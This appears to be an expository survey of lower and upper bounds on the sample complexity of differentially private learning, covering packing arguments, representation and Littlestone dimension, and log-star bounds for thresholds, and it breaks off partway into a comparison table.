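# Lower Bounds on Private Learning and the Effect of Public Unlabelled Data

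## Private learning and what a lower bound says

Private learning is the study of algorithms that learn a general rule from people's records while revealing very little about any one person. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2008) combined the theory of learning from random examples with differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a published result may depend on one person's data. In the paper's example, each record holds a patient's gender, age and blood pressure history, with a yes-or-no label for whether the patient has had a heart attack, and the aim is to learn a rule that predicts the label from the rest. Suppose a hospital wants to learn such a rule and publish it.

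Publishing a learned rule can reveal a patient's data, even though the rule is not a list of patients. Suppose each record contains only a blood pressure reading and whether the patient had a heart attack, and the hospital wants a cut-off at or above which it predicts one. The obvious method is to publish the lowest reading among the patients who had a heart attack, but that number is some patient's actual reading. Support vector machines, a more serious method, have the same flaw. They separate the yes cases from the no cases with a plane, and a small number of actual data points determine where the plane lies, as Kasiviswanathan and colleagues point out.

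How many more records does the hospital need if it must avoid such leaks? Stemmer and Tsfadia (2026) open *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* with a general form of this question, which is still only partly answered after eighteen years of work.

### Learning from random examples

The standard model treats patients as independent draws from an unknown probability distribution. The learner sees n of them with their labels and outputs a rule, a function that answers yes or no on any input. The rule's error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from the same distribution. Because an unlucky sample can mislead any method, the model allows the error to exceed a tolerance α with probability at most β. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the hospital accepts at most a 5% chance of getting a rule whose error is above 10%. This is called probably approximately correct (PAC)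 learning. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given α and β is its sample complexity.

A learner is judged against a hypothesis class H, a set of yes/no rules fixed in advance. In the realizable case, some rule in H gets every label right, and the learner's error must be at most α. In the agnostic case, there may be no such rule, and the learner's error must be within α of that of the best rule in H. The gap between the two is the excess error. Classifying people by whether they have had a heart attack is an agnostic problem, because no cut-off perfectly separates the two groups. Lower bounds usually concern the realizable case, which makes them stronger, because they show that even the easier task needs that many examples. A proper learner must output a rule in H, while an improper learner may output any rule. *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners* (Beimel,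 Nissim and Stemmer, 2014) recounts that this freedom barely reduces the number of examples needed without privacy but can reduce it greatly with privacy.

When the labels follow a cut-off, the leaky method above learns from a small sample. It errs only on readings between the true cut-off and the lowest positive reading in the sample. That stretch has probability above α only if all n patients missed a region of probability at least α, which happens with probability at most (1 − α)^n. Thirty patients are enough for α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, however finely the hospital measures blood pressure.

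### Differential privacy

Call two data sets neighbours if they have the same size and differ in one record. A randomised algorithm A satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε if, for all neighbours S and S′ and every set T of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T].

With ε = 0.1, swapping one patient's record for any other multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.1. Approximate differential privacy is the same condition with a small δ added to the right-hand side. Some papers, including *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026), instead let neighbours differ by the addition or deletion of a record. Switching between the two conventions changes only constant factors. The lowest-reading method fails under either convention, because replacing one patient can take the probability of a particular cut-off from 1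 to 0. A private learner whose output depends on its data has to randomise.

Differential privacy limits the ratio between output probabilities because limiting only their difference never works, as *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) shows. If the allowed difference is below 1/(2n), changing one record at a time turns any data set into any other in n steps, and the output distribution shifts by at most a half in total. At least half the time, then, the answer has nothing to do with the data. If the allowed difference is larger, an algorithm can publish a random patient's whole record half the time and still meet the requirement. The same example shows why δ has to be far smaller than 1/n.

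Differential privacy allows learning about people in general. In Vadhan's example, a study finds that smoking is associated with lung cancer, so anyone who knows that you smoke can infer that you are at higher risk. They could make the same inference even if you had not taken part in the study, so it does not violate differential privacy. The guarantee protects the people in the training data, but not the new patients to whom a doctor later applies the learned rule.

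An important consequence of the definition is post-processing. Anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is private with the same ε and δ. This is because, for any function f, the event "f of the output lands in T" is itself an event about the output, so the inequality already holds for it.

The other is group privacy. If S and S′ differ in k records, S can be changed into S′ one record at a time, and each step multiplies the bound on the ratio of probabilities by e^ε. Pure privacy therefore bounds the ratio by e^(kε), which is still a constraint even when every record changes. Under approximate privacy each step also adds a δ, which the later steps multiply, and these additions total at most k·e^(kε)·δ. Once k passes ln(1/δ)/ε, this term exceeds 1 and the inequality no longer constrains the probabilities. For ε = 0.1 and δ = one in a million, that threshold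 is about 138 records. At the same distance, pure privacy still limits the ratio to about a million. Vadhan attributes the additional power of approximate privacy to this gap.

### Thresholds, and how to measure a class

Threshold rules are the standard test case for private learning. Let the possible readings be the points 1 to N. Each rule answers yes exactly when the reading is at or above some point, so the class has N rules. Three quantities measure how rich this class is, and their values are very different.

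The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds can label a single point either way, but they cannot label two points in every way, because yes at the lower point forces yes at the higher one. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, whatever N is. Without privacy, the number of examples needed to learn a class is proportional to its VC dimension once α and β are fixed.

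The Littlestone dimension comes from online learning, where examples arrive one at a time and an adversary may pick them. The adversary names a point, waits for the learner's guess and declares it wrong, provided some rule in the class still agrees with every label so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest mistake tree, a complete binary tree with an input at each branching, where for every path of yes and no answers some rule in the class gives exactly those answers. Against thresholds, the adversary uses binary search. It names the middle point, and half of the thresholds survive whichever label it declares. With N points it can force log₂ N mistakes, rounded down, so 1,024 points give ten. A class is learnable under approximate differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone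 dimension is finite, as Moran and Yan recount.

The third quantity is log₂|H|, where |H| is the number of rules in the class. *Differentially Private PAC Learning* (2020), an overview of the field, gives the general order VC dimension ≤ Littlestone dimension ≤ log₂|H|. If the class labels a set of d points in every possible way, the points form a mistake tree of depth d, with a different point at each level repeated at every branching, so the Littlestone dimension is at least the VC dimension. A mistake tree of depth d has 2^d paths, each of which needs its own rule, so d is at most log₂|H|.

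Bounds for thresholds also involve log-star, written log*, which is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm of a number before the result is at most 1. Taking logarithms of 65,536 gives 16, 4, 2 and then 1, so its log-star is 4. The log-star of 2^65,536, a number with nearly twenty thousand digits, is 5. A sample size that grows like log-star is hardly a burden in practice, but any growth matters in theory because the VC dimension of thresholds stays at 1.

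### The exponential mechanism and the generic private learner

One private method works for every finite class. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues took it from McSherry and Talwar's work on auctions, where it has the name exponential mechanism. Count the mistakes that each rule h in H makes on the sample, and then pick a rule at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−ε · mistakes(h) / 2).

Changing one record changes each count by at most 1. Each weight then changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of the weights. Each rule's probability therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so the mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy.

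It is also accurate. A rule with k more mistakes than the best one has at most e^(−εk/2) times the best one's probability, and there are at most |H| such rules, so the chance of picking any of them is at most |H|·e^(−εk/2). The mechanism will therefore rarely make more than about (2/ε)·ln(|H|/β) mistakes beyond the minimum. This number does not depend on n, which means that as a share of the sample it shrinks as the sample grows. One danger is left, that some rule looks better on the sample than it really is. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that any rule's sample error is off by more than ρ by 2|H|·e^(−2nρ²). With ρ = α/3, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues find that the learner needs on the order of

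(ln|H| + ln(1/β)) · max{1/(εα), 1/α²}

examples, even in the agnostic case.

For the hospital, with α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, their argument with its constants kept gives about 6,400 patients if there are a thousand possible cut-offs, 10,500 if there are a million, and 29,000 if there are 2^64. Part of the jump from thirty comes from the agnostic case, which is harder even without privacy. The growth with N has a different source: the learner pays for the length of the list it chooses from. For a class of VC dimension d on |X| possible inputs, a counting result called Sauer's lemma limits the list to roughly |X|^d different rules, so d·ln|X| can stand in for ln|H|. (The learner must also weigh every rule on the list, which can take exponential time. Sample complexity leaves computing time out of account.)

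### What a lower bound asserts

One algorithm is enough to show that a given number of examples suffices, but a lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm. Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) prove a typical lower bound in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*. They consider any algorithm that learns thresholds on N points from m examples with α = β = 1/16, and that satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ of order 1/(m² log m). They show that m is at least a constant times log* N, so no finite number of examples is enough when there are infinitely many points.

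Equivalently, for any private algorithm with fewer examples, there is a distribution of inputs, and a threshold to label them, on which the algorithm misses its accuracy target. The bad distribution may depend on the algorithm. Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019), in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, note that if the learner knows the input distribution exactly and only the labelling rule is unknown, every class of finite VC dimension is privately learnable with roughly the usual number of examples. So for each distribution, there is a private learner that works on it. A hospital can conclude from the bound that no private learner with so few examples is guaranteed to work on every population, but not that private learning will fail on its own patients.

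A private learner has to be accurate only on typical samples from a distribution, but its privacy guarantee has to hold for all data sets, including contradictory ones that would never occur. To prove a lower bound, one can therefore run the algorithm on any data set that suits the argument, then use group privacy to extend the conclusions to the samples on which the algorithm must be accurate.

The standard bounds rest on four premises:

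1. Inputs and labels are both protected. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues require the learner to keep the entire record confidential: gender, age and blood pressure as well as the heart attack. Other researchers protect only the labels. Beimel and colleagues call that a much weaker requirement, and a bound for whole records need not hold for it.

2. The learner has no other data. Everything it sees falls under the privacy constraint. Alon, Bassily and Moran treat this as the special case, with zero public examples, of a setting in which the learner also holds data that need no protection, for instance from people who have agreed to share theirs. The hospital might have a public health survey with thousands of blood pressure readings and no word about heart attacks.

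3. The learner must succeed on every input distribution. Learning theorists call this distribution-free learning. It is closely tied to premise 2, because a public sample of inputs is partial knowledge of the distribution: with no public examples the learner knows nothing about it, and with an unlimited supply it knows everything.

4. The learner publishes a rule that anyone can apply to any input. By post-processing, people may then use the rule as often as they like at no further cost to privacy. That is a lot to release at once, and the log-star proof depends on it, since Alon and colleagues look at the published rule's answers across a whole interval of points together. A hospital that kept its rule on its own server and answered a limited number of queries would release far less, and the bound would not apply to it directly.

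## The packing argument under pure differential privacy

A short proof that privacy requires more examples uses point functions, rules that answer yes at exactly one input. Suppose a hospital's records each hold a 64-bit code for a patient's variant of some gene and a label for whether the patient has a certain disease. Only one variant causes the disease, and the hospital wants to publish a rule that predicts the disease from the code. If X is the set of possible codes, there are |X| candidate rules, one per code. No point function answers yes at two inputs, so the VC dimension is 1, and without privacy a fixed number of examples is enough however large X is.

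In 2010, Beimel, Kasiviswanathan and Nissim proved in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity for Private Learning and Private Data Release* that a proper learner with pure differential privacy needs a number of examples that grows with log |X|.

### One data set for each target

Let A be a learner that satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, takes n examples and always outputs a point function. Suppose that, for some α < 1, its error is at most α with probability at least 0.9 on every distribution. Let c_x be the point function that equals 1 at x.

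1. For each x in X, consider a population in which every patient carries variant x, and let c_x give the labels. The sample is then certain to be the data set D_x, which consists of n copies of the record (x, yes).

2. On this population c_x makes no mistakes. Every other point function answers no at x and is always wrong. So A succeeds only by publishing c_x, and Pr[A(D_x) = c_x] ≥ 0.9.

3. Fix one of these data sets, D_z. It differs from D_x in at most n records, so by group privacy Pr[A(D_z) = c_x] ≥ e^(−εn) · Pr[A(D_x) = c_x] ≥ 0.9·e^(−εn).

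4. This holds for every x in X at once. A single run on D_z publishes only one rule, so these |X| probabilities add up to at most 1, which gives |X| · 0.9 · e^(−εn) ≤ 1.

5. Taking logarithms, n ≥ ln(0.9|X|)/ε.

Researchers call this a packing argument because privacy forces |X| disjoint outcomes to share a total probability of 1. For 2^64 codes, the bound is 45 examples at ε = 1 and 443 at ε = 0.1. Without privacy, a single example from any of these populations is enough to determine the answer.

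The proof relies on the inputs being private when it uses group privacy to carry the guarantee from D_x to D_z. Every label in both data sets is yes, so they differ only in the patients' variants. If the learner did not have to keep the variants private, it could behave quite differently on the two data sets, and this step would fail.

A more natural population, in which patients don't all carry the same variant, gives a stronger bound. Let a share 1 − 2α of patients carry one common harmless variant and the rest carry x. Any point function other than c_x has error at least 2α. A sample rarely contains more than 4αn patients with variant x, so changing 4αn records is usually enough to produce a data set in which everybody has the common variant and is healthy. The exponent falls from εn to 4αεn, and the bound rises to about ln(|X|/2)/(4αε). For 64-bit codes, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is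 about 10,900 patients, compared with a few hundred without privacy. Beimel and colleagues give the bound as order (log|X| + log(1/β))/(εα), which the exponential mechanism matches up to a constant. They use the same kind of data set to show that publishing approximate counts for every code needs as many records.

The argument extends beyond point functions to any learner that must choose from a list H with no redundant rule, meaning that deleting any rule from H leaves some target on some distribution without an accurate rule. Such a learner needs on the order of ln|H|/ε examples.

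### How an improper learner escapes

A learner that may publish any rule can publish one that is accurate for many targets. For example, suppose everyone carries the same variant x, and x causes the disease. A rule that answers yes on half of X then makes no errors for half of the possible choices of x. The sets of acceptable outputs for different targets therefore overlap, so their probabilities can add up to far more than 1.

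One way to exploit this is to choose from a short list of rules. Beimel and colleagues show that a list of about log|X| rules can contain an accurate one for every target and distribution, so the exponential mechanism needs only on the order of log log|X| examples to choose from it. No fixed list can be much shorter. A list of fewer than 64 rules gives fewer than 2^64 patterns of answers, so two of the 2^64 codes must get the same answer from every rule on the list. If one of those codes is harmful, the other is harmless, and each makes up half the population, every rule on the list is wrong half the time.

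Their other learner does not use a short list, and its sample size does not depend on |X| at all. It keeps each record with probability α/4 and discards the rest. If a patient in the remaining sample has the disease, it takes the point function at that patient's variant, and otherwise the rule that always answers no. Then it goes through the whole of X and flips the answer at each input independently with probability α/8. (It also gives up and publishes nothing with probability α/8, which covers samples that contradict themselves.)

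The random flips add only α/8 to the expected error, and they also protect the patients. A record can influence the result only if the learner keeps it, and even then it can change the rule only at the patient's own variant, where a random flip might have produced the same answer. Keeping the record therefore makes any particular published rule at most 8/α times as likely, and the learner keeps it only with probability α/4. Changing one record therefore changes the probability of publishing any given rule by a factor of at most 4, which is pure differential privacy with ε = ln 4, about 1.4. Keeping each record with a smaller probability lowers ε, and repeating the procedure raises the chance of success. At α = 0.1 the basic version takes about 2,200 examples and succeeds a little less than half the time.

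With α = 0.1, the published rule outputs yes at about one code in eighty, or about 2 × 10^17 codes. It predicts well for this population because few patients carry the wrongly flagged codes, but it does not tell a doctor which variant causes the disease. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014), in *Private Learning and Sanitization*, recount that every improper learner of this kind must publish rules that output yes at exponentially many inputs. The packing calculation shows why. When the outputs are not disjoint, the sum in step 4 is the average number of inputs at which the published rule outputs yes, so that average is at least 0.9·e^(−εn)·|X|. For 100 examples and ε = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10^14 codes.

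### Representation dimension

In *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners*, Beimel and colleagues determined how far this freedom can reduce the number of examples for other classes. Their learner draws its list of candidate rules at random, before it looks at any data. A random list represents a class if, for every target in the class and every input distribution, the list has probability at least 3/4 of containing a rule with error at most 1/4. The representation dimension of the class is the logarithm of the length of the longest list that can be drawn, minimised over all ways of drawing lists that represent the class. Replacing the error bound of 1/4 or the failure probability of 1/4 with another constant below 1/2 would change the dimension only by a constant factor.

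For point functions, 23 rules are enough. Each rule answers yes at each input independently with probability 1/8. When a rule answers yes at the target, its expected error elsewhere is at most 1/8, so its error is at most 1/4 with probability at least 1/2. Each rule therefore has error at most 1/4 with probability at least 1/16, and the probability that none of the 23 does is at most (15/16)^23, about 0.23. The representation dimension of point functions is therefore at most ln 23, about 3.1, even if X is the set of all natural numbers.

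A small representation dimension gives a private learner, which draws a list of rules and uses the exponential mechanism to choose one. Drawing the list uses none of the privacy budget because the list does not depend on the data. To reduce the error from 1/4 to α, the learner uses majority votes, each over on the order of ln(1/α) rules, which multiplies the logarithm of the list's length by about the same factor. For point functions with α = 0.1, ε = ln 4 and success probability 1/2, the constants in the proof give about 1,100 examples, half as many as the flipping method needs.

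The converse is the packing argument without disjoint sets. Suppose a private learner succeeds at least half the time with n examples. Then for every target and distribution there is some sample on which it publishes a good rule with probability at least 1/2. Now run it on a dummy data set of n identical records that have nothing to do with the problem. By group privacy it still publishes a good rule with probability at least ½·e^(−εn). After 2 ln 4 · e^(εn) runs on the dummy data, the collected outputs contain a good rule with probability at least 3/4, so they form a random list that represents the class. The logarithm of its length is εn + 1.02, which gives

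n ≥ (representation dimension − 1.02)/ε.

Putting most of the probability on one dummy input, as before, adds a factor of 1/α. The argument again relies on the inputs being private, because the dummy data set replaces every patient's input as well as the label. The list must also work for every distribution, whereas a learner that knew its distribution would need a list only for that one.

Moran and Yan describe pure private learning as settled in the sense that the representation dimension determines which classes are learnable and, up to constants, how many examples they require, and the exponential mechanism achieves this sample size. However, the dimension is hard to compute because its definition ranges over every possible way of drawing lists. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer did not know whether it could be much larger than the VC dimension for any class.

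### Alice, Bob and the Littlestone dimension

Feldman and Xiao (2014) settled that question in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity* by relating it to an older problem. Alice holds a rule f from the class, Bob holds an input x, and both see the same random coin tosses. Alice sends Bob one message, from which he must compute f(x) with a small constant probability of error. The number of bits she needs to send is the one-way communication complexity of the class, which Feldman and Xiao proved equals the representation dimension up to a constant factor.

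For any given coin tosses, each message Alice might send gives Bob a rule for answering every x, so a k-bit protocol yields a random list of 2^k rules. Conversely, Alice and Bob can use the coins to draw the same random list, and Alice can send the position of a rule that is close to f. That rule is accurate on average over a distribution, but Bob needs the right answer at every x. Yao's minimax principle resolves this difference, because the best randomised protocol needs as many bits as the best protocol against the hardest distribution.

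Point functions are easy in this setting because Bob only has to tell whether x equals Alice's code. The coins determine four random subsets of the bit positions, and Alice sends the parity of her code's bits in each subset. Bob answers yes if all four parities match those of x. If the codes differ, each parity matches with probability 1/2, so Bob errs with probability 1/16. Four bits are enough for codes of any length, and the corresponding list has only sixteen rules.

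For other classes Alice's message has to be long, and mistake trees show this. Take a mistake tree of depth d, and suppose Alice has d random bits. She follows them down the tree, reading 1 as yes and 0 as no, and takes the rule f that gives exactly those answers. Bob knows her first i − 1 bits and wants the next one. He follows the bits he knows to a branching of the tree and takes the input x that stands there. By the definition of the tree, f(x) is Alice's next bit. A protocol for the class therefore lets Bob guess any of her bits from the ones before it. If he errs with probability e, the message must carry at least 1 − H(e) bits of information about each, where

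H(e) = e·log₂(1/e) + (1 − e)·log₂(1/(1 − e)).

Adding this up over the d bits shows that Alice must send at least (1 − H(e))·d bits, which is about 0.53d for e = 0.1. So every learner with pure differential privacy, proper or improper, needs a number of examples at least proportional to the Littlestone dimension.

Thresholds on N points have Littlestone dimension log₂ N, so learning them under pure differential privacy takes on the order of log N examples, and the exponential mechanism matches this up to a constant. In the corresponding communication problem, Bob has to decide whether his number is at least as large as Alice's, and no short fingerprint like the four parities is enough for him to do so. With the constants kept, the argument shows that at least about 200 patients are needed for 64-bit readings with α = β = ε = 0.1. If the readings are real numbers, no number of patients is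 enough.

The gap is wider for linear rules, which support vector machines use. With k measurements of b bits each, the VC dimension is k + 1, but Feldman and Xiao give the Littlestone dimension as b·k(k − 1)/2. For ten measurements of 16 bits, the VC dimension is 11 and the Littlestone dimension is 720.

The Littlestone dimension can also greatly underestimate the number of examples needed under pure privacy. Feldman and Xiao consider rules that answer yes exactly on one line of a p-by-p grid, with arithmetic modulo a prime p. Two points determine a line, so an online learner that answers no until corrected makes at most two mistakes, and the Littlestone dimension is 2. But Alice needs at least log₂ p − 7 bits to describe her line to Bob, so the number of examples needed grows without limit as p does.

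Under approximate differential privacy, the same class needs on the order of log(1/δ)/(αε) examples, regardless of p. Feldman and Xiao's learner splits the sample into groups and derives a rule from each. It publishes the most common rule if that rule's lead plus random noise is large enough, and otherwise publishes the rule that always answers no. Each patient belongs to only one group, and the chance that a patient's record is revealed because it tips the vote is at most δ.

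A nonzero δ weakens the packing proof in the same way. Group privacy then constrains nothing beyond about ln(1/δ)/ε changed records, so the proof cannot give a lower bound much above that number. In *Private Learning and Sanitization*, Beimel and colleagues observe that on the order of log(1/δ) examples are enough to learn a point function properly. For 64-bit codes and δ of one in a million, this replaces a factor of ln|X| ≈ 44 with ln(1/δ) ≈ 14. The reduction is modest here, but it grows without limit as the codes get longer.

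## Thresholds and the Littlestone dimension under approximate differential privacy

When δ > 0, group privacy gives no useful guarantee for data sets that differ in more than about ln(1/δ)/ε records, so the packing proof cannot give a bound that keeps growing with the number of inputs. A proof of such a bound has to compare data sets that differ in very few records, ideally one.

Bun, Nissim and colleagues (2015) proved such a lower bound for thresholds in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions*. No bound of this kind was known to hold for point functions, which could already be learned without one, and the same could have been true of thresholds. Earlier lower bounds for approximate privacy relied on high-dimensional data, as Bun notes in slides for a talk on the work, but thresholds are one-dimensional.

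### The interior point problem

The proof concerns a simpler task than learning, called the interior point problem. Given a list of n values from an ordered set X, the algorithm must output a value between the smallest and largest, inclusive. The answer need not be on the list. Without privacy the problem is trivial, because any data point is a valid answer. A private algorithm cannot just publish a data point, but it must still succeed with high probability, say 3/4, on every list.

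The algorithm must succeed on every list. If it only had to succeed on independent draws from a known population, it could ignore the draws and publish the population's median, which almost always lies between the smallest and the largest. The values in a hard list must therefore depend on one another.

An algorithm for this problem gives a proper learner for thresholds. Suppose the algorithm needs n values and some cut-off labels every patient correctly. The learner draws a sample of n/(2α) patients and runs the algorithm on the n/2 highest readings among the healthy and the n/2 lowest among those who had a heart attack. (If there are too few of either, it fills the gap with copies of the lowest or the highest value in X, respectively.) Any interior point of these n readings, used as a cut-off, mislabels at most n/2 patients, a fraction α of the sample. If the sample also has at least 4·ln(2/β)/α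 patients, the error on the whole population is very likely at most 2α. Replacing one patient changes at most two of the n readings, so the learner is private with roughly double the ε and δ.

Conversely, a proper learner can be used to solve the interior point problem. The reduction labels the lower half of the n values no and the upper half yes, then adds equal numbers of records with the lowest value in X, labelled no, and the highest value, labelled yes, until there are n/(3α) records. A cut-off outside the range of the original values mislabels n/2 records, which is a fraction 1.5α of the total, so a cut-off with error at most α must be an interior point.

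The learner is guaranteed to be accurate on random samples, but this list is fixed. The proof therefore treats the list as the population and draws the learner's sample from it with replacement. A record may then appear in the sample more than once, which weakens its protection, but most records do not appear at all. Bun, Nissim and colleagues show that the two effects cancel if the list is nine times as long as the sample. Proper threshold learning and the interior point problem therefore need the same number of records, up to a factor of order 1/α.

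### One more record, exponentially more values

Bun, Nissim and colleagues prove that for ε below 1/4 and δ at most 1/(50n²), any private algorithm that solves the interior point problem with probability 3/4 needs on the order of log*|X| records. The proof uses induction to build random lists of records on which every private algorithm fails. Each step adds one record and makes the range of values exponentially larger.

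Suppose the list has one record, which is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The algorithm must return that value, but replacing the record can barely change the output probabilities, so the algorithm is right with probability at most about 0.57.

Now suppose that random lists x₁, …, xₙ of values from 0 to S − 1 are already hard. Let y₀ be a number with S random digits in base b. For each i, let yᵢ copy the first xᵢ digits of y₀ and fill the remaining places with fresh random digits. In the example from Bun's slides, b is 10, the x values include 3, 5, 3 and 4, and y₀ is 8675309. The corresponding y values are 8674812, 8675365, 8671863 and 8675052.

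Anyone who could privately find an interior point y of the longer list could also find one for the x values, by counting how many leading digits y shares with y₀. If y is 8675113, the count is 4, which does lie between 3 and 5. The count works in general for two reasons:

- It is at least the smallest xᵢ. All the numbers on the longer list share that many leading digits, and so does every number between them.
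- It is almost never above the largest xᵢ. To go further, y would have to match the next digit of y₀, which is random and appears in no other record. As y₀ is a single record, privacy limits the chance of a match to e^ε/b + δ.

The procedure protects the x values because replacing xᵢ changes only yᵢ. A private algorithm that succeeded on the longer lists would therefore also succeed on the shorter ones, which is impossible.

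This argument changes only one record at a time, so δ enters once per step, without the factor e^(εk) that group privacy attaches to it. Setting b to 1/δ, with δ = 1/(50n²), keeps the total loss over all steps finite, and no private algorithm succeeds with probability above 0.64. Each added record raises the number of values from S to b^S, which gives 2 values for one record, 2,500 for two, and a number with 5,753 digits for three. The number of records an algorithm needs therefore grows like log*|X|, and no number is enough if X is infinite.

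Bun's slides trace the idea to distributed computing. Processors in a ring, each with its own identity number, must each choose one of three colours so that neighbours differ. Cole and Vishkin's method does this in about log-star rounds by repeatedly replacing a colour with the position of the first digit where it differs from the neighbour's. Linial proved that no method is essentially faster. The key to that proof is Ramsey theory, which also gives a second proof of the interior point bound and works for improper learners.

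### Improper learners

Alon and colleagues proved a log-star lower bound for thresholds on N points that holds for improper learners too. The reduction from learning to the interior point problem doesn't cover these learners, because it needs a published cut-off and an improper learner may publish a rule that answers yes at scattered places. Under pure privacy, allowing improper learners had removed the lower bound for point functions. The threshold bound takes α = β = 1/16, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/(1000·m²·log m), where m is the number of examples.

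The difficulty is that a learner's output can depend on its sample in arbitrary ways. Ramsey's theorem can be used to find points on which this dependence is simple. In its best-known case, any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. In general, if one colours all the groups of a given size in a large enough set with finitely many colours, the set contains a large subset whose groups of that size all have the same colour.

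Here each group is a set of m + 1 points, and its colour is a list of m + 1 probabilities, one for each point. To find the probability for a point, we leave that point out, label the lower half of the others no and the upper half yes, and run the learner on them. We then take the probability that the published rule answers yes at the omitted point, rounded to a multiple of 1/(100m). If N is large enough, there is a large set of points in which every group has the same colour. For samples from this set, the chance of a yes at any other point of the set depends, up to a tiny error, only on how many sample points lie below it. This holds for any learner, private or not. However, the size of the set is only about the number we get by starting from N and taking the logarithm m times.

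Privacy comes in next. Write pᵢ for the chance of a yes at a point with i sample points below it.

1. An accurate learner must mostly answer no low down and yes high up, so some pᵢ is at most about 1/3 and a later one at least about 2/3. There are only m steps between p₀ and pₘ, so at some step the chance rises by at least 1/(4m).

2. Place the sample so that almost the whole set lies between the neighbours of the sample point at that step, and let this one point move through the gap. Below it the chance of a yes is pᵢ₋₁, and above it the chance is pᵢ. The published rule therefore contains a faint trace of one patient's reading.

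3. Run the learner many times on the same data and average the published rules. On the order of m²·log m runs are enough to tell, at a given point, whether the reading lies above or below it. Binary search then finds the reading itself after testing only about log₂ k points, where k is the number of points in the gap.

4. Data sets with different readings in this position differ in one record. If the learner ran D times, the search would have to return each possible reading with probability at least ½·e^(−0.1D), whichever reading was the true one. These outcomes exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, which limits k to 2 raised to a power of order m²·log² m.

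The last step is another packing argument, this time between data sets at distance one. Over D runs, the δ terms add up to at most Dδ, which is small enough not to affect the argument because of the theorem's bound on δ. Combining the limit on k with the size of the set gives log* N ≤ m + log* m + O(1), so m must grow at least in proportion to log* N.

### From thresholds to every class

Alon and colleagues translate a 1978 result of Shelah's from model theory, a branch of logic, to show that a class of Littlestone dimension d contains k = ⌊log₂ d⌋ thresholds, meaning that there are points x₁, …, xₖ and rules h₁, …, hₖ in the class such that hᵢ outputs yes at xⱼ exactly when j ≥ i. A private learner for the class must also learn these rules, so it needs on the order of log* d examples. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no finite number of examples is enough.

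This rules out private learning of linear rules on real-valued measurements, since inputs along a line already produce all the thresholds. The result concerns the worst-case distribution, though, and Alon and colleagues point out that private learners exist for linear rules if the population leaves a wide margin on both sides of the separating plane. Alon, Bassily and Moran use the impossibility result to derive a lower bound on the number of public examples.

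Bun, Livni and Moran (2020) proved in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* that a finite Littlestone dimension is enough for private learning, a question that had been open for about a year. Their proof uses a property called global stability. A learner is globally stable on a distribution, with parameter η, if it outputs some single rule with probability at least η on a fresh random sample. Unlike differential privacy, which concerns the replacement of one record, global stability concerns the replacement of the whole sample.

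If the learner outputs only rules that fit its sample, any rule it outputs with probability at least η must be accurate. A rule with error a fits n random examples with probability (1 − a)ⁿ, which is at least η only if a ≤ ln(1/η)/n.

A globally stable learner is easy to make private. The private learner divides the patients into somewhat more than 1/η batches and runs the stable learner on each. Each patient is in one batch and so affects only one result, as in Feldman and Xiao's vote over lines on a grid. The stable rule very likely appears several times among the results. A private histogram adds noise to each rule's count and publishes the rules whose noisy counts are high enough. The exponential mechanism then uses fresh examples to choose an accurate rule from this short list.

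The harder part is to find a globally stable learner for a class of Littlestone dimension d. Bun, Livni and Moran start from an online algorithm that makes at most d mistakes on any sequence of examples that some rule in the class fits. On a random sample, it makes between 0 and d mistakes, so some number of mistakes occurs with probability at least 1/(d + 1).

Suppose that number is d. The algorithm must then have ended with the target rule, because if its rule were wrong anywhere, one more example there would cause a (d + 1)th mistake, so the frequent output is the target.

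Suppose instead that the number of mistakes is d − 1. The final rule may now vary from sample to sample. Take two samples on which the algorithm made d − 1 mistakes and compare the final rules. If the two rules are identical with probability at least 1/4, some single rule is common enough. If not, pick an input on which they disagree and toss a coin for its label. One of the two rules gets this example wrong. Adding the example to the end of that rule's sample forces the d-th mistake. The coin gives the true label half the time, and the algorithm must then end with the target. This happens with probability of order 1/d².

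For smaller numbers of mistakes, the learner runs a knockout tournament of such contests, which can take up to about 2^d coin tosses. All of them must come out right, so η can be as small as 2^(−2^(O(d))), and the number of examples is doubly exponential in d. Later work reduced this to order d·log d, a bound Moran and Yan proved in 2026. Stemmer and Tsfadia showed that some classes of VC dimension 2 need that many examples.

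Together, the two halves imply that a class is learnable under approximate differential privacy exactly when it is learnable online. But the private sample size and the online mistake bound can grow at very different rates. For thresholds over 2^64 points, an adversary can force an online learner to make 64 mistakes, while the private sample size grows only with log-star of the number of points. The equivalence also doesn't provide an efficient way to convert one kind of learner into the other.

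The theorem also implies that δ can be made much smaller. If a class has a learner with the modest guarantees in Alon and colleagues' theorem, where δ is only about 1/(n²·log n), then its Littlestone dimension is finite, so it also has a private learner whose δ is exponentially small in the number of examples. Bun, Livni and Moran explain that running the weak learner on a random part of a larger sample does not achieve this, because keeping one record in ten cuts δ by a factor of ten but needs a sample ten times as large, and δ has to fall much faster than that. They leave open whether some direct method could do it.

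### Algorithms that come close to log-star

The lower bound for thresholds stayed at log* N, while the upper bound came down to it over about a decade. The figures below omit some smaller factors and the dependence on ε, δ and α.

| Method | Growth with N | Value for N = 2^64 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential mechanism (pure privacy) | log₂ N | 64 |
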